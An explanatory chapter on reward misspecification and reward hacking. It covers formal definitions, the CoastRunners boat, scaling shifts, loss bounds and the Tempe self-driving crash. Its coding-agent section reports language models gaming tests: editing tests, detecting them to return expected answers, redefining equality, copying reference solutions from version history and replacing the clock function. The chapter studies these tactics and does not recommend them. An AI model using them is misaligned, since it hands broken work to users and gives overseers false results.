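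Skalse and colleagues infer that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend testing the resulting policies before deployment. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that no training process would encounter. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, which would score low on the specified measure and very high on the intended one. This possibility alone makes the pair of measures hackable. In the lottery example, an agent that maximises the specified measure and can get A takes A, and nobody loses anything. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and others (2022), who deliberately gave agents faulty rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

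### A definition based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues object that a test which almost every realistic measure fails can't identify a reasonable one. They start from how designers choose a stand-in. Designers imagine ordinary behaviour and pick something that goes with the result they want, as high speeds go with short journeys in ordinary traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues call the ordinary behaviour the base policy and define two terms by it:

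1. The specified measure is a correlated proxy if its rewards have a positive correlation with the intended rewards, over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse than the base policy on the intended measure, so that J\*(π) < J\*(base). The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it does this.

The first condition excludes measures that nobody would choose. If the specified reward is the negative of the intended reward, optimising it will do harm, but Laidlaw and colleagues would call that a bad choice of measure, not reward hacking. Under the second condition, optimisation counts as reward hacking only if designers would have done better to leave the base policy in place.

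The definition was tested in five environments, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators. In each one, the specified and intended rewards were correlated under the base policy, but an agent trained on the specified reward alone did worse than the base policy on the intended one. The traffic case shows why the correlation fails. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour contains almost no evidence about what happens to speed and journey times when a car does.

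The outcomes A, B and C show how far the two definitions can differ. In the first two rows, the base policy chooses each outcome a third of the time. In the last row, A is available only through the lottery, and the base policy chooses B and the lottery equally often.

| What the agent can choose | Hackable for Skalse and colleagues? | Hackable for Laidlaw and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | No | No |
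| A, B, C or any lottery between them | Yes | No, because the agent takes A |
| B or an even lottery between A and C | Yes | Yes, because the agent takes the lottery and scores 5, against 5.5 for the base policy |

In the last row, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.91 over the outcomes that the base policy produces, so a designer who looked at past behaviour would have had little reason to worry. Whether there is reward hacking also depends on the base policy. If the base policy always took the lottery, the trained agent would do no worse than the base policy, so there would be no reward hacking.

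A definition that compares an agent with a weak base policy can also miss a large loss. In the vacuum cleaner example, with 12 steps and 3 units of dirt, a sluggish base policy might collect one unit at each of steps 3, 7 and 11. The floor is then clean at the end of two steps, and the two rewards have a weak positive correlation. A cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again, leaving the floor clean for four steps, beats that base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would therefore not count this as reward hacking, though the floor is clean for six fewer steps than under the best plan. Skalse and colleagues' definition does count it.

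The stricter definition suits someone who wants a guarantee before training and is willing to restrict the agent's policies to get it. Someone who already has a tolerable system and wants to know whether training has made it worse is better served by the definition based on correlation. That definition also leads to a remedy, which is to keep the trained policy close to the base policy.

### The boat that went in circles

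OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of a wrong measure in a trained agent. In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats, and most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race and used the game to test learning agents. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

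The points probably worked well enough for human players because they already wanted to win the race, whereas the agent had only the points to guide it. The first of several remedies OpenAI suggested was to let the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish. Copying conduct goes against the textbook's advice, but it makes sense when people can show what they want more easily than define it. The boat is a single anecdote about an agent that learned only from a score, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

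### Coding agents and their tests

Better figures exist for language models that write software. Programmers commonly check code with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected answer. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software, and agents can often read or even change the tests.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately made the performance measure conflict with the goal. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In some tasks they changed one expected answer, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions gave the specification priority, but an agent could pass the tests only by violating it. For the SWE-bench tasks,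 they also checked that neither the original correct solution nor an empty one would pass.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer had been changed, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison was true.

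The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked them to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The rate stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the request to pass the tests, which suggests that the models were not cheating only because they had been given an impossible order. It fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 when the prompt told them to stop and explain any faulty test. On SWE-bench, where the prompt was already strict, giving the models a way to hand a faulty task to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

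Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. These rates come from tasks that can't be solved honestly, so they don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses different tasks and reports much lower rates, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

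Agents also cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. In a 2025 report, METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST, a broader set of mainly software tasks. METR suggested that the difference might come partly from whether the agent can see the scoring function. One trick was to replace the function that reads the clock, so that the program timing the results got false readings.

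Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) quote METR's percentages and provide newer ones in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They examined 3,810 attempts that had already passed, on five sets of tasks, and used language models to judge whether each pass was legitimate. They counted a pass as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly bypassed the evaluation or misrepresented its work, and that this was relevant to the grade. The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs.

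| Developer and model | Tasks passed and compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The most common violation was looking up the reference solution in the project's version history, which the task's designers had left accessible. The rate fell sharply in the newest models, so a more capable model does not necessarily cheat more. The reason for the fall is unclear because Luo and colleagues did not equalise the models' access to the internet or to version histories. Some of the fall could also arise because a model that stops cheating may fail a task it used to pass, which removes that task from the comparison. This explains little of Anthropic's decline, since Fable 5 had violations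 in 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

The judging has limits too. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and agreed on 31. The automatic judges matched them on all 31, but this is weak evidence of how well the judges handle the harder cases where people disagreed.

Other studies also disagree about whether better models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models did less of what they call reward hacking. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked one feature at a time, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. They measured reward hacking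 as the share of visible tests an agent passed minus the share of hidden tests it passed. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count as reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap. One of their agents built a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which was clearly not an honest attempt. But an agent that tries to write a database and can't make its parts fit together also has a positive gap. The two cases may be equally bad for a customer who receives broken software, but they are very different for someone who wants to know whether the agent exploited the tests, and better programming skill will reduce only the honest failures.

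The choice of what to count can greatly change an evaluation's result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

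When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks had no data left. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

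## Why the resulting behaviour surprises its designers

An agent's behaviour can follow entirely from what its designers wrote and still surprise them. In the example of the vacuum cleaner with 12 steps and 3 units of dirt, the program, model and measure determine what the machine does, apart from ties, and a patient person can work it out on paper. But there are 531,441 ways to fill 12 steps with three actions, and a designer who pictures the machine cleaning up and then waiting has considered only one of them. In most real tasks, nobody could check all the possibilities.

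### Knowing the result but not the moves

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have predicted its every move. If they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did by making the same moves themselves. But they knew that it chose moves for their chance of winning, so they could expect it to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. As a program gets better at a task, people become less sure of its individual actions and surer of the outcome.

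*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about the next move of both programs, but should expect Deep Blue to do much better over the whole game. A strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good move that the observer overlooked. The effect disappears in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

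*Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a passenger who can't predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport but can predict that they will arrive. The passenger can predict this because the two agree on the destination. If the driver has misheard it, the passenger will feel just as confident, and may not see any turn odd enough to make him suspect a mistake. Designers who have specified a wrong measure are in the same position. They can predict that a capable agent will score well on R̂, but they can infer little from this about its score on R\*.

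Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. The claim needs qualifying, because a deterministic program does the same thing whenever it runs with the same inputs. Designers can therefore find out what it will do by running a copy in a test environment. But this is observation rather than prediction, and what they learn applies to the real environment only to the extent that the test environment matches it.

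The same kind of search also produces welcome surprises. In 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and won the second game with the help of a 37th move so unusual that commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2018) collected many more surprises in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In digital evolution, a computer repeatedly copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes and keeps the ones that score well. One team looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk with different amounts of foot contact, and expected to find none for zero contact, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, scored simulated creatures on their average speed, hoping they would learn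 to walk, but they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over.

Sims's result was disappointing because speed over a few seconds is a poor stand-in for walking, whereas winning is what people want from a Go program. A surprising strategy is therefore weak evidence that the measure is wrong. The anecdotes also don't show how often either kind of surprise occurs, because researchers tend to remember and repeat the funny ones.

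### When a small change switches the best policy

Suppose a robot can reach a house by a path in 10 minutes, or through a garden in 7 minutes, trampling 3 flowers on the way. Its performance measure gives a penalty of 1 per minute and w per flower, so the penalty is 10 for the path and 7 + 3w for the garden. If w is 1.01, the garden's penalty is 10.03 and the robot takes the path, but if w is 0.99, the garden's penalty is 9.97 and the robot tramples 3 flowers on every trip.

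How much this matters depends on the intended measure. If a flower is worth 5 minutes to the owner, the garden route is as bad as a 22-minute trip, so lowering w from 1.01 to 0.99 raises the loss from 0 to 12. If a flower is worth one minute, the two routes are equally good and the switch does no harm. In either case, a designer who watches the robot's own score will notice almost nothing, because the score for its best route falls only from 10 to 9.97.

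*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this. Q(s, a) is the highest return an agent can get after taking action a in state s. If no reward changes by more than ε, no Q value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, that limit is 10ε. Small changes in the measure therefore cause only small changes in the best achievable score, but they can change the best policy abruptly where two actions tie. Xu shows this by raising Q for one of the tied actions by a tiny amount and working backwards to the rewards that would produce the new values. These rewards differ from the originals by at most 1 + γ times that amount, yet however small the increase, the raised action becomes the only best one in that state.

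Errors in the reward are less likely to change the best action when it leads the others by a wide margin. Suppose the best action's value in every state is at least g higher than any other action's. Changing each reward by at most ε moves each value by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the same if ε is less than g(1 − γ)/2. In the robot's case, the lead at w = 1.01 is only 0.03.

Xu argues that ties are common when developers train language models, because many different chains of reasoning lead to the same answer and a reward for correct answers scores them all equally. A sound derivation then gets the same reward as a shortcut with an invented justification, and a slight bonus or penalty can determine which scores higher. Developers can also use this deliberately, for example by adding a small length penalty to get shorter answers. The theorem covers policies that are exactly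 optimal, which trained networks seldom are, so it shows that jumps can happen but not how often.

One remedy is entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. Xu proves that this makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, with some loss of performance. Suppose the robot takes the garden with probability 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the garden's cost minus the path's. It takes the garden on 49.3% of trips at w = 1.01 and on 50.7% at w = 0.99, so the jump is gone. But at w = 2, where the path's cost is lower by 3, the robot still tramples the flowers on 4.7% of trips.

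### Sudden shifts as agents improve

The best policy can also change while the measure stays the same. If w is 0.5 and a clumsy robot needs 9 minutes to get through the garden, that route costs 10.5, so the robot keeps to the path. Its engineers gradually improve its legs, and once the garden takes 8 minutes and costs 9.5, the robot goes through the flowers. The measure was just as wrong before, but the robot was too slow to benefit from the error, so the engineers saw no sign of it in the robot's behaviour.

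Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether trained agents behave like this. They built nine wrong measures across four simulated environments and trained neural networks on each, the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Then they scored the agents on the intended measure.

| Environment | Error in the specified measure | Did larger networks do worse on R\*? | Was there a sudden shift? |
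|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
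| Riverraid (Atari game) | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of total cost | Yes | No |

The clearest shift came with the measure that rewards average speed, which also led self-driving cars to block the on-ramps in Laidlaw and colleagues' study. In these experiments, small networks let the car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Only networks above a certain size learned to stop it on the ramp. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, so they scored very well on the measure they were given. The researchers counted this as a failure because the intended measure included the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

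In the glucose simulation, the decline was gradual. Larger networks gave patients more insulin, which reduced dangerous episodes of low blood sugar. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Whether this counts as harm depends on whose measure is treated as the intended one. Pan and colleagues chose that of a patient who is short of money.

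Besides larger networks, longer training and finer control can make an agent more capable. In Riverraid, longer training on the measure that gave smooth movement too little weight first raised the intended score and then lowered it, although larger networks had caused no such drop. In the traffic simulation, finer control of the car's acceleration lowered the intended score while the specified score stayed roughly constant. But greater ability can also help under a wrong measure. When Riverraid agents were penalised for shooting, those with larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points in the game.

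The correlation between the two measures would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues found that it was strongly positive in most cases, even where the intended score fell. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had judged acceptable. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88.9% of the time in a traffic task, but only 45.2% of the time in a pandemic task. Guessing would give 50%. Every detector they listed scored below 60% on at least one task.

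These experiments used tiny networks by present standards. In the on-ramp case, the acceptable policy used for comparison had one hidden layer of four units. Because of the shifts, a designer who tests a small version cannot simply extend the trend to a large one. But the shifts appeared between separately trained agents, so they don't show that a single agent changes suddenly as it learns.

### What later work found

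Later researchers have mostly studied a smoother version of the problem, in which the agent stays the same and somebody optimises its specified score harder. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports earlier findings that the gap between specified and intended scores grows predictably with optimisation. It concludes that too much training on a flawed measure will eventually lower the quality of the model's answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the specified measure is always too high by the same amount. This measure still ranks all answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm, however many there are to choose from.

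*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a more limited result. Suppose a developer can adjust the strength of optimisation, and increasing it always shifts probability towards answers with higher specified scores. Under the paper's conditions, the expected intended score then changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who has seen the expected intended score rise and then start to fall can conclude that more optimisation won't raise it again, but a rise alone doesn't show whether a fall will follow. The theorem covers only adjustments that shift probability in this way, and changing the size of a network may alter its behaviour in other ways.

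A model's behaviour can reverse more than once during training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small language models that went from hacking their reward to solving problems honestly, then back to hacking. To find the cause, the researchers capped how many correct solutions could count in each training update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner the models returned to hacking. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct never returned to it, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer problems correctly, still did. The models switched back when honest solutions brought too little reward compared with hacking. The steady effect of the cap on timing suggests that developers could predict some of these reversals by tracking how much reward honest solutions bring.

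Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests was smaller for stronger models but widened with the amount of code a task required. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 among tasks over 25,000 lines. However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

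### Choosing the plan that looks best

A planner's predictions contain errors, so the plan that looks best tends to be one whose value the planner has overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the 100 will be about 2.5 on average, so the planner expects 2.5 from a plan worth nothing. The figure is about 1.5 with 10 plans and about 3.9 with 10,000.

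In this example the curse only causes disappointment, since no plan was better than the one chosen. It leads to worse choices when the planner understands some plans less well than others. If we add one familiar plan that is worth 1 and estimated exactly right, the chance that all 100 unfamiliar plans look worse is about 3 in 100 million. The planner will almost always choose a plan it has misjudged over the one that works.

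Searching through more plans increases the overestimate of the chosen plan's value. So does using a model that is accurate in ordinary situations and poor elsewhere, because its estimates for unusual plans have large errors. A careful planner would adjust each estimate towards what plans of that kind usually achieve, and adjust it more where it knows less. Errors in the performance measure have the same effect. If R̂ scores some plans too high and others too low at random, the chosen plan will tend to be one that it scores too high.

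### A perfect reward function that fails

A flawed model can also make a planner miss a good plan. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) uses a simple video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires bullets at three targets near the top. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in the middle of a target earns 20. The planner tries out actions in a learned model, which predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of the current one.

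In one version of the game, the patch is too small to include the bullet below the target, so the model cannot predict the shape of the explosion correctly. Talvitie gives the planner the reward function that someone who knew the rules would write, which checks for an explosion at each target and awards the right number of points. It is correct for every image the real game can produce. But when the planner simulates a successful shot, the model draws a garbled explosion that the reward function does not detect, so the planner registers only the penalty for firing. The planner fails even when Talvitie trains the model with a method designed to keep its predictions stable.

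The remedy was to teach the reward function about the model's mistakes. Talvitie ran the game and the model side by side with the same actions, and trained the reward function to give each imagined image the reward that the real game paid at that moment. With this training, and the same flawed model, the planner did about as well as one with a perfect model. A theorem explains why. If the game is deterministic and the actions in the trial runs don't depend on what happens in them, the average error in the planner's estimate of a T-step return is at most

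E|R(s₁, a₁) − R̂(z₁, a₁)| + γE|R(s₂, a₂) − R̂(z₂, a₂)| + … + γᵀ⁻¹E|R(s_T, a_T) − R̂(z_T, a_T)|

The states a model imagines can differ from the real game's states at the same steps, as long as the rewards attached to them are right. In the game Shooter, designers could not correct a bad measure and a bad model separately, although the two are usually separate faults, because a measure that agrees with the intended one in every possible situation can still fail when the model imagines impossible ones.

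### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the software's records that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

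The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier movements. It classified the woman first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before briefly settling on a bicycle. Whenever an object's type changed, the software discarded its earlier movements. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, although it had a category for pedestrians. The NTSB traces this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

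The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. A rule then held back braking for one second, because Uber had worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. The software was also designed not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Its recorded speeds imply that it was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact. Even at that point, if the software had predicted her path correctly, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's braking limits.

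The crash is good evidence that a missing assumption in a model can make an agent fail even when it has good sensors and enough time. It provides little evidence of a wrong performance measure, although the rule against sudden braking did put some weight on avoiding false alarms. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software. She was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

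### What past behaviour can show

Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much observers can learn from such a record about an agent's choices in new conditions. They generously assume that the agent always takes the action its model rates best, that the observers know what it is maximising, and that its model correctly predicts the effect of every action in the environment where they have watched it. The observers then try to rule out at least one action that the agent might take in a changed environment.

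Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Whether a patient recovers depends on the treatment, on blood pressure, which is either at level 0 or level 1, and on unmeasured factors. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match completely for the original patients but differ for the new ones.

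| Patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0, but observers can't tell the two apart from their past behaviour. Only 40% of the original patients had blood pressure at level 1. All of these recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. How the other 60% would respond at level 1 is unknown, so the recovery rate among the new patients could be from 40% to 100% with treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0. Because these ranges overlap, observers can't rule out either choice.

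A record is more useful when the new conditions resemble ones that were common in it. If 90% of the original patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for treatment 1 and 45% to 55% for treatment 0, so observers could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers who know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, cannot rule out any action, whatever the record contains.

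Uncertainty about the agent's goal widens the ranges further. Suppose the AI has learned its own idea of recovery, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows recovery. The record then puts weaker limits on what the AI might choose, and no limits if nobody knows how its idea relates to the doctors' measure. The CoinRun agent's goal was uncertain in this way because "reach the coin" and "move right" had produced the same behaviour in training.

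Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's policy reveals how its environment works. This is consistent with the example, because their theorem recovers the probabilities of the environment the agent was trained in, and the second drug changes what determines the patients' blood pressure. More observations of the original patients would not help predict the AI's behaviour, because the example already assumes that the observers know everything about them. It would help to watch the AI, or test its model, where other conditions have been altered. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent whose model is correct in several environments is more predictable in a new one. Testers still have to choose which conditions to alter, and at Uber somebody would have had to think of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

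## How much harm a wrong measure can do

Designers can sometimes work out an upper limit on the harm an agent could do, even when they can't predict its behaviour. This limit depends more on the size of the largest error in the specified measure R̂ than on how often R̂ is wrong, because an agent that maximises R̂ seeks whatever scores highest on it.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose the rewards under R̂ and the intended measure R\* never differ by more than ε, in any state and for any action. Over a whole run, the differences add up to at most

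ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

so no policy's return on one measure is further than this from its return on the other. Let π̂ be the best policy on R̂ and π\* the best policy on R\*. Then

J\*(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ Ĵ(π\*) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J\*(π\*) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy on R̂, and the other two follow from the limit on the differences. The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

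With ε at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100. It loses the full 2 if R̂ gives 0.50 per step to each of two activities, one worth 0.51 and the other 0.49, and the agent always picks the worse one, losing 0.02 per step. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the maximum loss to 20 and the highest possible return to 1,000, so the share stays at 2%.

The bound holds in every environment, however capable the agent is. Its weakness is that it requires R̂ to be nearly right everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the two measures differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. For example, when self-driving cars block an on-ramp, the journey times of the drivers behind them can increase without limit.

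### Why a small average error guarantees nothing

Designers who test a measure on a sample of situations learn its average error, which gives no such bound. Suppose the world has a million states and R̂ is exactly right in all but one. R̂ gives that state 1 point when its true worth is 0, and the best of the other states is worth 0.9. The average error is one millionth of a point. But with γ at 0.99, an agent that can enter the misjudged state at once and stay there gets 100 on R̂ and 0 on R\*. It could have had 90 on both by staying in the best other state, so it loses all 90. The agent would choose the misjudged state even if it had to take ten steps in states worth 0 to get there, because 1 point per step from the eleventh step onwards is worth 90.4 at the start, which is more than 90.

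The bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) still applies, but ε is now 1, so the bound is 200, which is more than the agent could lose.

An error can also be large compared with what the agent can earn on average, even if it is small compared with the largest reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the designers want the agent to reach a terminal goal, and an instrumental goal is a state that is useful only because it leads there. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If R̂ mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, the agent maximises R̂ by staying at the instrumental goal for ever.

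### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but includes only some of them in the performance measure R̂. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot raises R̂ as far as it can. If it settles in some state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that R̂ includes.

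The damage may be modest. In one example, a company that runs a content recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system's measure counts only revenue and engagement, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss does not exceed 5.9 because, under this constraint, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

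Their main theorem gives the condition for much worse results. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u to the designers form a closed region of limited size. When this holds, optimising any incomplete measure eventually takes utility below any given u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, so there is no limit to the damage. If the region is unlimited for some u, the result fails for at least one incomplete measure.

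A factory with a fixed budget illustrates the condition. Let a be the change in its output and b the change in its maintenance, with a + b at most 0, and let the owner's utility be 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b). Utility is highest in the present state, where a and b are both 0, and its value there is 0. A robot scored on output alone moves as much of the budget as it can from maintenance to output.

| How far maintenance can fall | Gain in output | Owner's utility |
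|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | −146 |
| 10 | 10 | −22,000 |

If the owner's utility were a + b, the robot could make the same changes without leaving her worse off. The theorem therefore depends on diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that its condition holds if, roughly, each attribute contributes separately to utility and each additional unit adds less utility relative to the resources it takes. This is true of many things people want, so the assumption is reasonable.

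The assumption of unlimited optimisation is harder to accept. The theorem describes the state the robot eventually reaches, but in the recommendation example the company gains at first and loses only later. A system that stops optimising early enough can leave its owner better off even if its measure is incomplete.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth (2026) found the model insightful but too narrow, because it covers only measures that ignore some attributes completely. Designers could instead write a measure that responds to every attribute but is simpler than what they want.

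### Measures that are nearly right

Cross and colleagues look for measures that are nearly correct but still catastrophic, meaning that optimising them ever more strongly drives the intended value down to its minimum, whatever optimisation method the agent uses and wherever it starts. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the designers deploy an agent if its measure disagrees with theirs in at most a share β of the states.

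One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The designers want both trains to go straight, because turning slows them down. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Value to the designers | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's measure and the designers' measure agree on three of the four settings, but an agent that maximises its own measure crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if the designers rate no state as a perfect 1, and don't rate all states equally, some catastrophic measure will pass any test that allows the measure to be wrong about even one state. To rule out such a measure for a junction with 20 switches, a test would have to check all 1,048,576 settings.

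Designers are safer when they rate more states as perfect, because a measure then has to contain more errors to be catastrophic. If they use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic measure must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. With 1,000 perfect states, that means at least 1,001 errors.

In a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of atoms in a box, no test of this kind is strict enough. Designers can require that the probability of the measures differing by more than a tiny amount be tiny. A measure that matches the intended one except for a narrow enough spike at the worst state would still pass, and if the spike were high enough, the worst state would score highest.

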